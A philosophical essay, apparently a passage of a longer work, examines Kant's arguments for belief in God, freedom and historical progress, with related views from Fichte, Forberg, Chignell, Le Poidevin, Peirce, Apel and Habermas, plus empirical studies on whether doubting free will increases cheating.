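Forberg's position is honest about God, but his use of the word "religion" may mislead, since most people who heard that the teacher had religion would assume that she believed in something. He admits that the ordinary meaning of belief is the theoretical one and that philosophers should perhaps never have abandoned it. His final question is whether practical belief is more a playful concept than a serious one, and he leaves readers to decide whether he was only playing with them.

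### Fichte's God and Fichte's dismissal

Fichte agreed with much of the essay but thought it did not go far enough, so he printed his own beside it. As Edwards explains, Fichte rejected every attempt to infer a creator from the world of the senses, which he saw only as the stage on which free beings do their duty. But he was certain that the world of free beings has a moral order in which "every truly good act must succeed", though he did not mean that good people will be comfortable. He identified God with this order and denied that God is a separate substance. For him, a true atheist is someone who calculates the consequences of doing her duty before deciding whether to do it.

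Late in 1798, an anonymous pamphlet, written as letters from a father to his son at university, accused both men of atheism. Its author argued that people who did not fear punishment after death would do wrong whenever they expected to get away with it, and that Forberg, who ran a school, was especially dangerous. On 19 November, the government of Saxony ordered its universities to confiscate the journal and threatened to keep Saxon students away from Jena unless the neighbouring dukes investigated. Fichte replied with a public appeal that called a God who hands out pleasures for good behaviour an idol. In 1799, he wrote privately to a Weimar official that he would resign if the government there censured him. The Weimar government gave him and Niethammer a mild rebuke for indiscretion and, in a postscript, accepted his resignation. Students petitioned for him twice, without success. Goethe,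 who had helped to bring Fichte to Jena, later wrote that he would have voted against his own son for using such language to a government.

Forberg received only a mild censure. In 1799 Kant published a statement dissociating himself from Fichte's philosophy, but it was directed at Fichte's system and does not show what Kant thought of Forberg. *Das Göttliche. Der Atheismusstreit und die Wende im Denken Fichtes* (2017) treats the dispute as the turning point after which Fichte started from an absolute being, or God, instead of the self.

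Edwards condemns the authorities but thinks the charge against Fichte had some basis, since people who speak of God do not usually mean the moral order. Fichte offers the discouraged teacher more than Forberg does, because he assures her that no good act is wasted. But she cannot offer a prayer of thanks to an impersonal order when a pupil recovers. Fichte's assurance also goes well beyond what Kant thought anyone could know. Friedrich Heinrich Jacobi wrote to Fichte in 1799 that goodness and truth must rest on something that exists before us and independently of us. Alkazemi explains that Jacobi thought morality was an empty thought if it came from the human subject alone.

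### God as a symbol

Some of Kant's interpreters take religious doctrines to be pictures of moral ideas. James DiCenso holds that Kant uses them to present our moral ideals in "imaginatively enhanced or pictorial form" and never engages with any of them literally. In *Kant and Religion* (2020), Allen Wood interprets Christian talk of a person's relationship with God as a symbol of the person's relationship to herself. Suppose the teacher once sent a boy home in anger and he was killed on the way. Neither he nor his parents can forgive her now. On Wood's account, the thought of a God who forgives gives her an emotionally richer way of living with what she did.

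Kant says that people need symbols for the highest concepts of reason (6:109), and he hopes that they will one day be able to do without the historical parts of their religions (6:121). But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these passages are about doctrines such as the fall of Adam, not about the postulates. Kant can call the story of Eden a symbol of our tendency to do wrong without calling God a symbol. Wood interprets Christian doctrines as symbols but keeps belief in God. Chignell (2022), in *Kant, Wood and Moral Arguments*, points out that Wood's book also defends an argument that the moral person must assent to God's existence. Someone who wants symbols without any assent has to follow DiCenso rather than Wood.

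The symbolic view fits Kant's account of the spirit of prayer, in which a person tries only to improve herself. It fits forgiveness less well. If forgiveness is a relationship between the teacher and herself, she has to do the forgiving, and she may think she has no right to. Many believers take comfort in the belief that someone else, who knows exactly what happened, has forgiven them. She can answer that a symbol may change how she feels even if there is nobody behind it, as a funeral helps people accept a death. That is true, but then she is relying on the symbol's effect on her, which may weaken once she describes it to herself in this way.

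### Hope and demoralization

Kant wrote that his question "What may I hope?" was both practical and theoretical (A805/B833). Yet, as Chignell (2023), in *Demoralization and Hope*, observes, hope plays no part in the best-known version of his argument for God, which goes straight from duty to belief. Chignell finds a different argument in Kant's works of the 1790s, where Kant tells each of us to act as if everything depended on us, and says that only then may we hope that a higher wisdom will complete our efforts (6:101). The argument runs roughly as follows:

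1. I ought to do what is right.
2. If I could not hope that the world will finally be just, I would despair.
3. Despair would weaken my resolve to do what I still think I ought to do.
4. It is therefore a serious moral advantage, for me at least, to be able to hope for final justice.
5. Hope of this kind requires firm assent that the powers in the actual world can bring final justice about.
6. They can do so only if there is a God and a future life.
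7. There is not enough evidence to settle whether God and a future life exist, so I am morally justified in believing in them, unless I find a moral reason not to.

Chignell calls the combination of despair and lost resolve demoralization. The demoralized teacher still believes in her duty, like someone who gives money to the poor every year because she ought to, but finds it harder each year because she sees no sign that it reaches them. Kant describes a harsher choice in a student's lecture notes, where a person who believes in neither God nor another world must be either a fool, who follows virtue and expects nothing from it, or a knave, who gives virtue up (29:777–8).

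This argument has an advantage over the one in the *Critique of Practical Reason* because it requires only that the teacher have a duty to act rightly, not that she also have a duty to bring about a perfectly just world. But it applies only to people who would otherwise lose heart, and Chignell allows that it may not apply to a few moral saints.

Hope does not replace belief in this argument, because step 5 makes belief a condition of hope. Chignell agrees that most hopes do not require belief. A mathematician can hope that Goldbach's conjecture is true without assenting to its possibility. If a mathematical statement is possibly true, it is necessarily true, so he would otherwise have to believe the conjecture merely because he hoped for it. But Chignell thinks that the deep hopes around which we organise our lives do require belief.

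This seems doubtful. A woman whose daughter has an incurable disease may spend twenty years raising money for research without a view on whether a cure is possible. Her hope could hardly shape her life more, and she may be better protected against discouragement than a woman who was sure of a cure and sees every trial fail. Chignell could reply that most people in her position come to think a cure is possible, and that those who don't are more likely to give up. That may be so, but we would need to study such people to find out.

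If hope does not need this assent, Kant's minimum may be enough for it. The teacher can hope that God will finally do justice as long as she thinks there may be a God. In his essay "Theism", John Stuart Mill similarly moves the supernatural from the region of belief to "that of simple hope". Chignell uses the passage as the epigraph to his chapter *Rational hope, possibility, and divine action*. The teacher can also hope without expecting success. Chignell describes Kant's outlook in the 1794 essay "The End of All Things" as, at best, a hopeful pessimism.

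Hope in God can also help someone resist temptation. Suppose a warlord offers to pay for the school if the teacher lets him recruit the older boys. If she thinks everything depends on her, she may persuade herself that saving the school justifies accepting. *The Right, the Good, and the Threat of Despair* argues that hoping in God is the best way to acknowledge that outcomes matter while keeping an uncompromising commitment to the moral law. The teacher can refuse the money, still care what happens to the school, and hope that its future does not rest only with her. Someone without religious hope might also refuse, but she would have to accept that her refusal may only have made things worse.

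Many hopes that sustain people have nothing to do with God. Chignell, in *Inefficacy, Despair, and Difference-Making*, gives a secular version of the argument, starting from the duty not to take part in a wrongful kind of production. One person's refusal may change nothing, but she can hope that enough others will refuse too. The teacher can likewise hope that peace will come and that her surviving pupils will rebuild the country. But peace would come too late for those who have died. Only a future life could do them justice, so if their deaths are what discourages her, no secular hope will be enough.

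### Is it dishonest to believe because one needs to?

Wood rejects the argument from demoralization. He compares the moral benefit of a belief to a bribe for believing that seven is not a prime number. He thinks either may give me a motive to get myself to believe something, but no reason to think it is true.

Chignell replies that the argument applies only where there is no persuasive evidence on either side, whereas anyone can check whether seven is prime. The teacher wants to continue doing what she has already decided to do, not to make herself feel better or gain a reward. She must give up the belief if it leads her to neglect another duty or fails to sustain her. Kant says that I may keep a persuasion for my own use if it suits me, as long as I do not try to make it count for others (A822/B850).

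These replies show that the belief need not be corrupt, but they do not give her a reason to think it true. Chignell does not claim that they do, since he thinks the justification is moral. She is honest if she tells herself that she believes partly because she needs to. She may not be able to go on believing after admitting this, but some people do, just as some people trust a friend while knowing that loyalty influences their judgement.

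Chignell also uses psychology to answer the objection that an impersonal moral law could produce a just world as well as God could. He thinks many people can persevere only if someone is aware of their efforts, cares about them and may be merciful when they fail. They may also need this person to be perfectly good and impossible to defeat. This fairly describes many believers, but people's needs vary, and Chignell allows that Fichte's moral order may be enough to sustain some of them. Kant wanted more than an argument that works for some people, because he thought the moral law led every rational being to the same God.

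### Playing at religion

Religious fictionalists go further than those who only hope. They think religious practice is worth continuing even though its claims are false or its participants do not assert them. Vaihinger, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Vaihinger* calls the father of fictionalism, applied his theory to religion and praised Forberg as a forerunner. Neuber (2021), in *Vaihinger, Scholz und die Religionsphilosophie des Als Ob*, examines this application and the objections of the German philosopher Heinrich Scholz, which implied that the theory was hostile to religion.

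The philosopher Robin Le Poidevin develops a recent version in *Religious Fictionalism* (2019). He compares worship to a game of make-believe. Readers of *Anna Karenina* grieve for Anna although they know she never lived, and they may become kinder as a result. Similarly, a worshipper can enter into the story of a loving God, feel gratitude or remorse within it, and be better for it afterwards. Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science who attended synagogue, also recommended that people immerse themselves in their religion without believing everything in it.

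A fictionalist can pray in words more easily than Fichte, because her story includes a person to address. Kant would object that she behaves as though she were convinced of God's presence. But he condemned people who do this in the hope of winning favour, and she expects none. She is more like an actor, who deceives nobody by saying "I am the Prince of Denmark".

A churchgoer who recites the creed without believing it is like an actor only if everybody knows she is acting. A theatre audience knows this, but the people beside her in church will think she means it. She could tell them, and in some congregations nobody would mind, but in others she could no longer take part in the same way.

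Fiction also supports people less than hope does when things go badly. The teacher may leave a service feeling braver, just as she may after reading a novel about courage. But if she is convinced that the dead will never receive justice, she will still be convinced of it when she returns to the camp. Le Poidevin can reply that her character may have changed by then, so that she needs less consolation. This is possible, but an atheist might get the same benefit from friends or music, without the awkwardness of the creed.

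Which of these attitudes a person can take depends partly on what she already thinks. If she is certain that there is no God, she cannot hope that there is one, and must choose between fiction, symbols and Forberg's determination to act as if good could succeed. If she thinks that God may exist, she can hope, and has less need to pretend. Her prayers can also be honest in a way that Kant overlooked. The philosopher Anthony Kenny compared an agnostic's prayer to the cry of someone adrift at sea who does not know whether anyone can hear. Such a person does not pretend to be sure that someone is there, and nobody would think her mad for calling out.

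Suppose a dying woman in the camp asks the teacher whether she will see her son again. If the teacher has the firm belief Kant describes, she can say she believes so, but not that she knows it. If she is a fictionalist, she can say yes only as part of a story that the woman does not know is a story. If she follows Forberg, she can sit with the woman and keep the school open the next day, but she has no answer to give. If she hopes, she can sincerely say "I hope so", though the woman may have wanted more.

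## Must we assume that we are free and that history can improve?

The teacher in the refugee camp can hope that there is a God without assuming it. But when she decides whether to take the warlord's money, it seems she must assume that the decision is up to her. If she keeps the school open for the sake of her country's future, it seems she must also assume that the country can improve. Kant thinks we are entitled to both assumptions, though we can prove neither. His arguments for them do not rely on God, so a reader who rejects his religious postulates may still accept them.

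### Freedom and the laws of nature

In the third antinomy, the two sides disagree about whether anyone or anything can begin a series of events without being caused to by an earlier event (A444–51/B472–9). Kant calls this power transcendental freedom. Its defender argues that if every event followed from an earlier one by laws of nature, each cause would need another cause before it. No event would then have a complete explanation, though the law of nature itself requires a sufficient cause for everything that happens. The opponent replies that a free act would have no connection with what came before it, and that if such acts occurred, we could no longer rely on the connection between events that lets us tell experience from dreaming.

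Kant rejects both sides of the first antinomy. But in the antinomy about freedom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks both sides may be right, because the defender of freedom need not be talking about something in space and time.

Kant illustrates this with a man who tells a malicious lie and causes a scandal (A554–5/B582–3). We trace the lie to his bad upbringing, the company he keeps and his shameless temperament, just as we would investigate any natural effect. We still blame him, as if he had begun a new series of events with the lie, because we think reason could have led him to act otherwise. Kant presents this as an example of a regulative principle. We use the idea of freedom to judge the man, but it doesn't help a psychologist explain why people lie.

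Kant insists that this shows only that freedom does not conflict with nature, not that freedom is real or even possible (A558/B586). Even this modest result raises a difficulty. He says in the *Critique of Practical Reason* that if we knew all of a person's motives and circumstances, we could predict his conduct as reliably as an eclipse, and he would still be free (5:99). The liar must then have freely chosen, outside time, the character that all his acts express. But his acts also follow by natural laws from events before his birth. The philosopher Ralph Walker objected that if my timeless choice is responsible for my acts, it seems responsible for all the events that led to them, so I could be blamed for the First World War. A reader may reasonably prefer to say that we do not know how freedom and natural causes fit together.

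### Deciding under the idea of freedom

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant tries to do without a theoretical proof of freedom. He argues that a being who can act only "under the idea of freedom" is for that reason really free in a practical respect (4:448), and that the laws that go with freedom apply to such a being just as if its will had been proved free.

Kant supports this with a point about judgement. If a juror learns that she concluded the accused was guilty only because somebody had drugged her coffee, she will no longer regard the conclusion as her own judgement, and she will go back to the evidence. As she does so, she has to think of herself as able to follow the evidence, and she cannot treat her present reasoning as another effect of the drug. Kant thinks that someone deciding what to do must likewise regard herself as the author of her principles.

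This shows that she must think her reasons can guide her, but not that she must think she has transcendental freedom. Peter van Inwagen argued in 1983 that we can deliberate between two options only if we believe that both are open to us. A man who believes that one of two doors is locked, but does not know which, cannot deliberate about which door to leave by, though he can deliberate about which to try. Now suppose both doors are unlocked and a reliable psychologist has put a prediction of his choice in a sealed envelope. He can still compare the doors, because he does not know the prediction, and the psychologist made it by working out how he will compare them. He needs to believe that his choice will settle which way he goes, and he can believe this even if earlier events will settle his choice.

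Kant would not call this freedom. He compares someone who acts only from inner causes of this kind to a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that moves by itself once wound up (5:97). But he makes this comparison because he thinks we could not hold such a person responsible, not because he thinks they could not deliberate.

Even if we did have to presuppose transcendental freedom in order to deliberate, that might not give us a reason to believe in it. When I make an appointment for next week, I presuppose that I will be alive then, but making the appointment is not evidence that I will be. The presupposition of freedom is harder to give up, because anyone deciding whether to give it up is already deliberating. But by Kant's own account, transcendental illusion also persists after we have seen through it, so our inability to give up a thought does not show that it is true.

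Kant seems to accept this in the *Groundwork*. He says that freedom is only an idea of reason, whose objective reality is in itself doubtful (4:455), and that it belongs to a standpoint we have to take in order to think of ourselves as acting on reasons (4:458). His argument therefore gives us a right to treat ourselves as free when we act, and to hold ourselves to the corresponding laws, but it does not give us the firm assent he calls belief.

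### From duty to freedom

Three years later, Kant argued in the other direction. He says that freedom is the ground of the moral law, but that we know of our freedom only through the moral law (5:4n). He imagines a man who claims that he cannot resist his lust (5:30). The man would soon find that he could if he were going to be hanged immediately afterwards on a gallows outside the house. Kant then imagines that the man's prince threatens him with the same death unless he gives false evidence against an honourable man. He may not be sure that he would refuse, but he must admit that he could. He judges that he can refuse because he is aware that he ought to, and so he discovers a freedom he would not otherwise have known.

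Kant also counts freedom as a postulate, but he holds that the moral law itself presupposes it, so even someone who doubts that we must aim at the highest good can accept the argument for freedom. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, Kant even says that freedom is the one idea of reason whose object belongs among the facts, because it shows itself in what we do (5:468).

A sceptic can reverse the argument and say that since nobody can act otherwise than he does, the man has no duty to refuse. Kant starts from the awareness of duty, which he calls a fact of reason because we cannot derive it from anything more basic (5:31). This seems a strong position, since most of us are surer that it is wrong to send an innocent man to his death than of any theory about causes. But "he could refuse" may mean only that he would refuse if he chose to, which can be true even if earlier events determine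 his choice. Our certainty about duty therefore supports the claim that we can do what we ought, but it does not show that this ability must be transcendental freedom.

### Do people behave worse when they doubt free will?

In a 1783 review, Kant wrote that even the most determined fatalist has to act as if he were free whenever wisdom and duty are at stake (8:13). He meant that anyone who makes a decision is committed to acting this way, whatever theory she holds. Some psychologists have made a different claim, that people behave worse when persuaded that they have no free will. If so, this might be a reason not to spread the idea, but it would not show that we are free, and Kant's argument does not depend on it.

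The best-known evidence comes from *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008). In the first experiment, 30 students read one of two passages by the biologist Francis Crick, either one saying that free will is an illusion or one about consciousness that did not mention free will. The students then had to do 20 sums in their heads. The experimenters told them that, because of a fault, the answer would appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar. Those who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear 14 times on average, and the others fewer than 10 times. This is weak evidence of dishonesty, because students who were merely listless and did not press the space bar were also counted as cheating.

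The second experiment avoided this problem. It had 122 students in five groups, one of which spent 15 minutes thinking about deterministic statements, such as that we are biological computers. Students in three of the groups then marked their own answers to 15 problems, shredded the sheets and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer. The determinism group took more money than any other. But Vohs and Schooler knew only the total taken in each session of two to five students, so a few people may have done all the cheating. The differences among the five groups were significant in the published paper (p < .01), but Vohs and Schooler later corrected p to .068. This means that if the groups did not really differ, differences this large would still turn up about 7 per cent of the time, and psychologists usually require less than 5. A direct comparison between the determinism group and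 the other four still gave p = .01.

Other researchers could not reproduce the results. Buttrick and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, repeated the first experiment with 621 participants, some of whom received a clearer text and a better questionnaire. The text about free will changed neither what people believed nor how much they cheated.

Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020), in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, ran five online studies, three of which gave participants a chance to cheat. In the largest, 982 people read either deterministic or neutral statements, took a 15-question test and reported their own scores, with $10 prizes for the top ten. Those who read the deterministic statements rated their belief in free will about seven points lower on a scale from 0 to 100, but they reported 9.9 correct answers on average, compared with 10.1 for the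 others. This is the most useful of the studies because the statements weakened belief in free will without increasing cheating. But seven points is a small change, so we cannot tell how people would behave if they stopped believing in free will.

Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, including Schooler, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (2022). On average, anti-free-will messages lowered belief in free will by 0.29 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. In the eight experiments on cheating, cheating rose by an average of 0.39 of a standard deviation, but the plausible range ran from a slight decrease to a very large increase. The effect tended to appear in the small studies but not the large ones, as we would expect if researchers mostly publish small studies that find something.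 When the researchers corrected for this, the effect disappeared. With only eight experiments, the correction is uncertain too, so we can conclude only that nobody has shown that doubting free will makes people cheat.

Reading a text against free will may not even change what people believe. Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026), in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, found that the change in reported belief was still there a week later, but that it vanished when they made sure participants did not connect the later questionnaire with the text. Some participants may have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

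Not every recent result is negative. In *Free will and trolley dilemmas*, Andrade, Gamboa and Campo-Redondo (2026) asked 88 Venezuelan students whether they would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. Of the 44 who had read a deterministic text, 33 said yes, compared with 41 of the 44 who had read a neutral one. In another group of 88, six of those who had read the deterministic text said they would not ruin their shoes to save a drowning child, and none of those who had read the neutral text said this. But the groups were small, the choices were imaginary, and the researchers did not check whether the text had changed anyone's belief in free will.

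Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *Not the free will worth looking for*, offer a good explanation for the failures. They suggest that people judging a wrong act consider whether the person had a choice, not whether human beings in general have free will. The same may be true when people decide what to do themselves. A student with a pile of dollar coins in front of her knows that she can take eight or ten, and reading Crick does not change that. The lack of effect fits Kant's remark about the fatalist but does not confirm it, since we would expect the same result if people forgot the text.

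### A guiding thread for historians

Kant connects freedom with history in *Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Purpose* (1784). He says that whatever we think about free will, human actions as they appear follow natural laws like all other events. People marry for their own reasons, for example, yet the yearly number of marriages in a large country is about as regular as the weather (8:17). He suggests we might find a similar order in history, though nobody planned it.

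Kant starts from the premise that a creature's natural capacities are meant to develop fully at some time. He argues that no one lives long enough to learn the full use of reason, so human beings can develop it only over many generations, each passing on what it has learned. They do so largely through conflict. We want company but also want our own way, a combination Kant calls unsocial sociability, and our ambition and greed drive us to work and invent things. He compares us to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because they compete for light (8:22). Competition is useful only under laws that everyone must obey, so people have to form states. The harm and expense of wars should eventually push these states into a league. Kant hopes that after several upheavals, a cosmopolitan condition will emerge in which human beings can develop all their capacities.

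Kant offers the idea of historical progress as a "guiding thread" for a historian who would otherwise have only unconnected facts, and he does not want it to replace ordinary research (8:29–30). Used this way, the idea is regulative. A historian can study a war and ask whether it led to better laws, without claiming to know that wars always do.

The thread can mislead a historian, however. Kant follows it from Greece to Rome to modern Europe, which he says will probably one day give laws to all the other continents, and he includes other peoples only as episodes (8:29). A historian who did the same would miss whatever those peoples had achieved that did not lead to Europe. Kant also defends the idea with an argument that is not available for a regulative idea. He says that if our capacities were never going to develop, they would be pointless, and that this would destroy all practical principles.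 But a person who never develops her talent for music still has all her duties, and natural capacities can be pointless, like the eyes of cave fish.

### The reply to Mendelssohn

Nine years later, Kant found a better argument. Moses Mendelssohn had written in *Jerusalem* (1783) that individuals make moral progress but humankind only rises and falls within fixed limits. He was disagreeing with his friend Gotthold Ephraim Lessing, who saw history as the education of the human race. Kant replied in the last part of his 1793 essay on theory and practice that each of us has a duty to influence posterity so that it becomes better, and that we must therefore assume this is possible (8:309). History may give us many reasons to doubt it. But until someone makes these doubts certain, I may not exchange my duty for the prudent rule of not attempting what cannot be done. Kant says that he does not have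 to prove his assumption and that his opponent has to prove the opposite.

Kant adds that past failure does not show that something is impossible. People failed to fly for thousands of years before the Montgolfier brothers' balloon carried two men over Paris in 1783. Kant also thinks that Mendelssohn, who worked so hard for the enlightenment and welfare of his people, must have hoped for progress. But that work shows only that Mendelssohn thought he could help the people around him.

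It seems impossible to prove that humankind will never improve, so Kant may be demanding a proof that no opponent could give. A fanatic who thought he had a duty to convert the whole world could likewise demand proof that he will never succeed, and Kant would have to answer him as he would the nationalist, by denying the duty. The burden-of-proof argument can therefore defend only a duty that has been established on other grounds.

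His argument also leaves out how likely success is. A rescuer after an avalanche may have two victims to search for, one almost certainly dead and the other probably alive. Nobody has proved that the first is dead, so her duty to look for him still stands, but she should begin with the second. A government that wants peace may likewise have to choose between working for a world treaty that will almost certainly fail and paying for a mission that could prevent one war. If it ignores the chances of success, it may let people die whom it could have saved. According to *Duty, nature, right*, Kant's reply to Mendelssohn is incomplete because Kant insists that individuals have a duty to further progress but cannot say conclusively how they might act on it.

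These objections do not refute Kant's main point, which is stronger here than in his argument for God. The highest good requires God because human beings cannot bring it about by themselves, but they can make laws fairer and prevent particular wars. These gains are worth having even if no more follow. Whether history improves is also a question about experience, so the evidence can change. In 1798, Kant offered as evidence of progress the sympathy that people outside France had openly shown for the French Revolution, although it was dangerous to do so (7:85).

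It is less clear that we need to believe in progress, which is not one of Kant's three postulates. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says that we have a duty to act in accordance with the idea of perpetual peace, but no duty to assume that it is achievable. The duty holds even if there is not the slightest likelihood that peace will come about, so long as nobody can show that it is impossible (6:354). By this time he asks only that we act as if peace were something real, though perhaps it is not. Forberg would say something close to this about the moral government of the world a year later.

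### Nature's guarantee

In *On Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposes that states should have republican constitutions, join a federation, and give foreigners the right to visit without being treated as enemies. In a supplement, he adds that nature guarantees perpetual peace (8:360–8).

He means that people's selfish motives push them in this direction. He says that even a nation of devils could set up a state if they were intelligent, because each would want laws to protect him from the others (8:366). Differences of language and religion make it hard for one ruler to absorb all the other states. Trade gives governments a reason to prevent wars, because they need the money it brings in.

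Historians can test these claims, and the results are mixed. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other in 1914 but still went to war. But the political scientist Michael Doyle pointed out in 1983 that liberal states had hardly ever fought one another. This supports Kant's view that citizens who have to pay for a war and fight in it will be slow to vote for one (8:350), although liberal states have often attacked non-liberal states.

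Kant says we cannot use this "guarantee" to predict the future. It is enough only for practical purposes, and makes it our duty to work for an end that is not merely imaginary (8:368). So he is again answering someone who says peace is impossible, this time by describing how it could happen even if people stayed as selfish as they are. This concedes something to Mendelssohn, who was talking about morality. In 1798, Kant accepted that progress would bring more lawful behaviour, not necessarily better motives (7:91).

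### Excuses

Even if nature uses wars to bring about peace, a general cannot justify his war by claiming to help nature, since Kant distinguishes what nature wills from what we ought to do. When Kant says that nature wills something, he means that nature does it whether we want it or not, not that it gives us a duty to do it (8:365). The general also cannot know that his own war will have the result he promises, since we cannot use Kant's guarantee of peace to predict anything.

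Others have argued that they may harm people now for the sake of those people's progress. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that despotism is a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided the aim is to improve them. Kant had already rejected this argument. He considers the claim that Europeans may take land by force because this will civilise its inhabitants, and answers that good intentions cannot wash away the injustice of the means (6:353).

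Kant is less convincing about the past. In 1784 he found it strange that earlier generations seem to work only for the sake of later ones, who alone will live in the building their ancestors put up (8:20), but he thought this was unavoidable if a species of mortal beings is to develop its reason. A historian can say that a famine benefited later people by leading to better laws on the grain trade. But she should not say that this makes up for the famine, because the people who starved got nothing from it. Kant's own argument for a future life relies on the idea that each person's happiness matters separately, so he cannot consistently add up gains and losses across generations.

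Expecting progress could also make people passive, since there seems little point in working for something that nature will bring about anyway. Kant answers that we can hasten it. VoegelinView's *Kant's Teaching of Historical Progress and Its Cosmopolitan Goal* connects this answer with his practical proposals for peace. We know too little about the future to rely on progress happening without our help.

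Delay is the excuse that Kant's view comes closest to allowing. In *On Perpetual Peace*, he lets rulers postpone some reforms, such as restoring freedom to a state they have taken over, if acting too soon would defeat the purpose. But they may not postpone them for ever, as the emperor Augustus did when he promised to pay on the Greek calends, a date that did not exist (8:347). However, the ruler himself judges when the time has come, and he benefits from waiting. He can always say that his subjects are not ready yet. Kant also denies them the right to rebel and allows them only to complain in print (8:299–304). A better rule would require a ruler who wants to delay to name the obstacle and show what he is doing to remove it, and to restore his subjects' freedom if he cannot do this.

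## Can we aim at truth or full agreement if we could never tell that we had reached it?

A ruler's subjects can tell whether he has given them back their freedom, but other aims are harder to check. Suppose people in a village fall ill, and a chemist tries to find out whether the tannery upstream poisoned their well. She may find strong evidence that it did, but later evidence could still prove her wrong, so she can never be sure that she has the truth and not just a good case. When the villagers meet to decide what to do, they want a decision that everyone it affects would accept after a fair discussion. They cannot be sure they have reached one either, since somebody with a good objection may have stayed at home.

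Several philosophers after Kant thought that truth or full agreement could still guide us, much as his imaginary focus guides scientists. Their critics doubt that anyone can be guided by an aim she would not recognise on reaching it.

### The opinion we would finally reach

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), the founder of pragmatism, thought that we make a concept clear by asking what practical effects we expect from the things it applies to. When we call a diamond hard, for example, we mean that few other substances will scratch it. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce applied this rule to truth. If a belief is true, we expect people who investigate the matter to end up holding it, whatever they thought at the start. He concluded that "the truth" means the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate".

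His example is the speed of light. One astronomer works it out from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, while others use the laboratory methods of Hippolyte Fizeau and Léon Foucault. Their results differ at first but converge as they improve their methods. Fizeau's 1849 figure was about 5 per cent too high, and Foucault's 1862 figure was within 1 per cent of the modern value.

Peirce allowed that humankind might accept a false belief for as long as our species exists, so he did not mean that whatever people agree on is true. In that case, the truth would be what some later species would conclude if it investigated for long enough.

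This definition has trouble with facts that have left no trace. Either a traveller drank from the village well on a certain day in 1700 or he did not, but if nobody recorded it, we may never be able to find out. Peirce replied that we cannot say in advance which questions science will answer, since nobody had expected to learn what the stars are made of. That reply works for stars, because their light still reaches us, but it is a poor one for the traveller. Klemick points out in *Of Hopes and Hinges* that Peirce needs a reason to think that all lost facts would come to light, including how many times Winston Churchill sneezed in 1945, and not just a lack of proof that a particular one will stay lost.

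Fitch's paradox raises a logical difficulty too. Suppose it is true that the traveller drank from the well and that nobody ever knows it. Nobody could know this whole statement, because anyone who did would know that he drank, and then it would be false that nobody ever knows it. So if every truth can be known, there are no truths that nobody ever knows, which is hard to believe. Thomas Dabay argues that Peirce can escape the paradox and keep his definition of truth by treating inquiry as something that never ends. A reader who is unwilling to accept this can give up the definition and keep what Peirce says about hope.

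### Hoping that a question has an answer

In early notes, Peirce wrote that any two people who investigate any question long enough will agree. By 1893 he was more careful, saying that we cannot be sure the community will ever settle a given question, and that we may only hope it will settle the ones we are working on. The chemist has to hope that she can find out what happened to the well, but she need not suppose that every other question has an answer.

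Peirce explained why the assumption that inquiry will succeed is a hope and not a belief. If he has written cheques for 500 dollars, he needs to have 500 dollars in the bank, but that need does not change his balance. He compared an inquirer to a whist player with three cards left, who can save the trick she needs only if the other cards lie in a certain way. She is right to play as if they do, though she has no evidence of it. Unlike William James, Peirce did not think her need entitled her to believe that the cards lie that way.

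He connected this with Kant, calling a regulative principle "an intellectual hope". The hope resembles the relative assumptions that Kant allows for the sake of research. But it is more modest than the idea of nature as a complete system, because it concerns one question at a time and the chemist may see that question settled to everyone's satisfaction. It also differs from a practical postulate, since the chemist can drop her hope when she drops the investigation.

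Andrew Howat instead reads Peirce's link between truth and final agreement as what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a hinge, something we can neither support with reasons nor doubt without doubting nearly everything else. Klemick objects that Peirce did not ask for certainty of this kind. Peirce says that inquirers often carry on even though they have little confidence that their question has an answer.

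Hope does not always justify acting as if the hoped-for thing were true. Klemick imagines a lottery with ten one-dollar tickets and a million-dollar prize. It would be sensible to buy a ticket and hope to win, but not to put down a deposit on a mansion before the draw. Paying the deposit does not improve the chance of winning, whereas the general in Peirce's example, who must capture a position to save his country, can succeed only if he plans as though there were a way to do it. Klemick adds that the general has a stronger case for planning this way if his evidence does not count against success and if a great deal depends on it.

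This gives the chemist a reason to start and a way to know when to stop. If she learns that a flood has washed out the well and destroyed every sample, she has evidence that she will never find the answer and should turn to something else. The more general hope that people can discover some truths is safer because, as Klemick argues, nobody could have good evidence against it without having discovered a truth. None of this requires Peirce's definition, since the chemist can hope that her methods will lead her to the truth without thinking that the truth is whatever they would lead to.

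### The ideal discussion

Karl-Otto Apel (1922–2017), who introduced many German readers to Peirce, made the community of investigators a condition of all argument. He held that anyone who argues, even silently with herself, presupposes both the real community in which she learned to speak and reason and an ideal community whose members would fully understand her arguments and judge them correctly. A sceptic who denies this has to offer reasons that she expects others to assess, so her act of arguing contradicts her claim. Apel concluded that we have a duty to preserve the real community and to try to bring about the ideal one within it. He regarded the ideal community as a regulative idea in Kant's sense.

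His friend Jürgen Habermas found an early model of such discussion in the salons of educated Europeans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, the participants were supposed to treat one another as equals and discuss matters of common concern without social or economic pressure. They probably never fully did so, but Habermas did not think the ideal was a mere disguise for their interests. He took part in public argument himself, publishing newspaper essays from 1953 until November 2025, four months before he died at 96 (Pensky 2026, *Jürgen Habermas*).

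In a 1973 essay, Habermas held that to call a statement true is to claim that everyone could come to agree with it in a discussion decided only by the better argument. He called the conditions for such a discussion the ideal speech situation. Everyone can take part, with the same chance to make claims, question them and say what they feel or want, and nobody is under pressure. If a tannery employs half of a village, a worker who fears dismissal may keep quiet about what he saw, and an agreement reached without his account would not meet these conditions.

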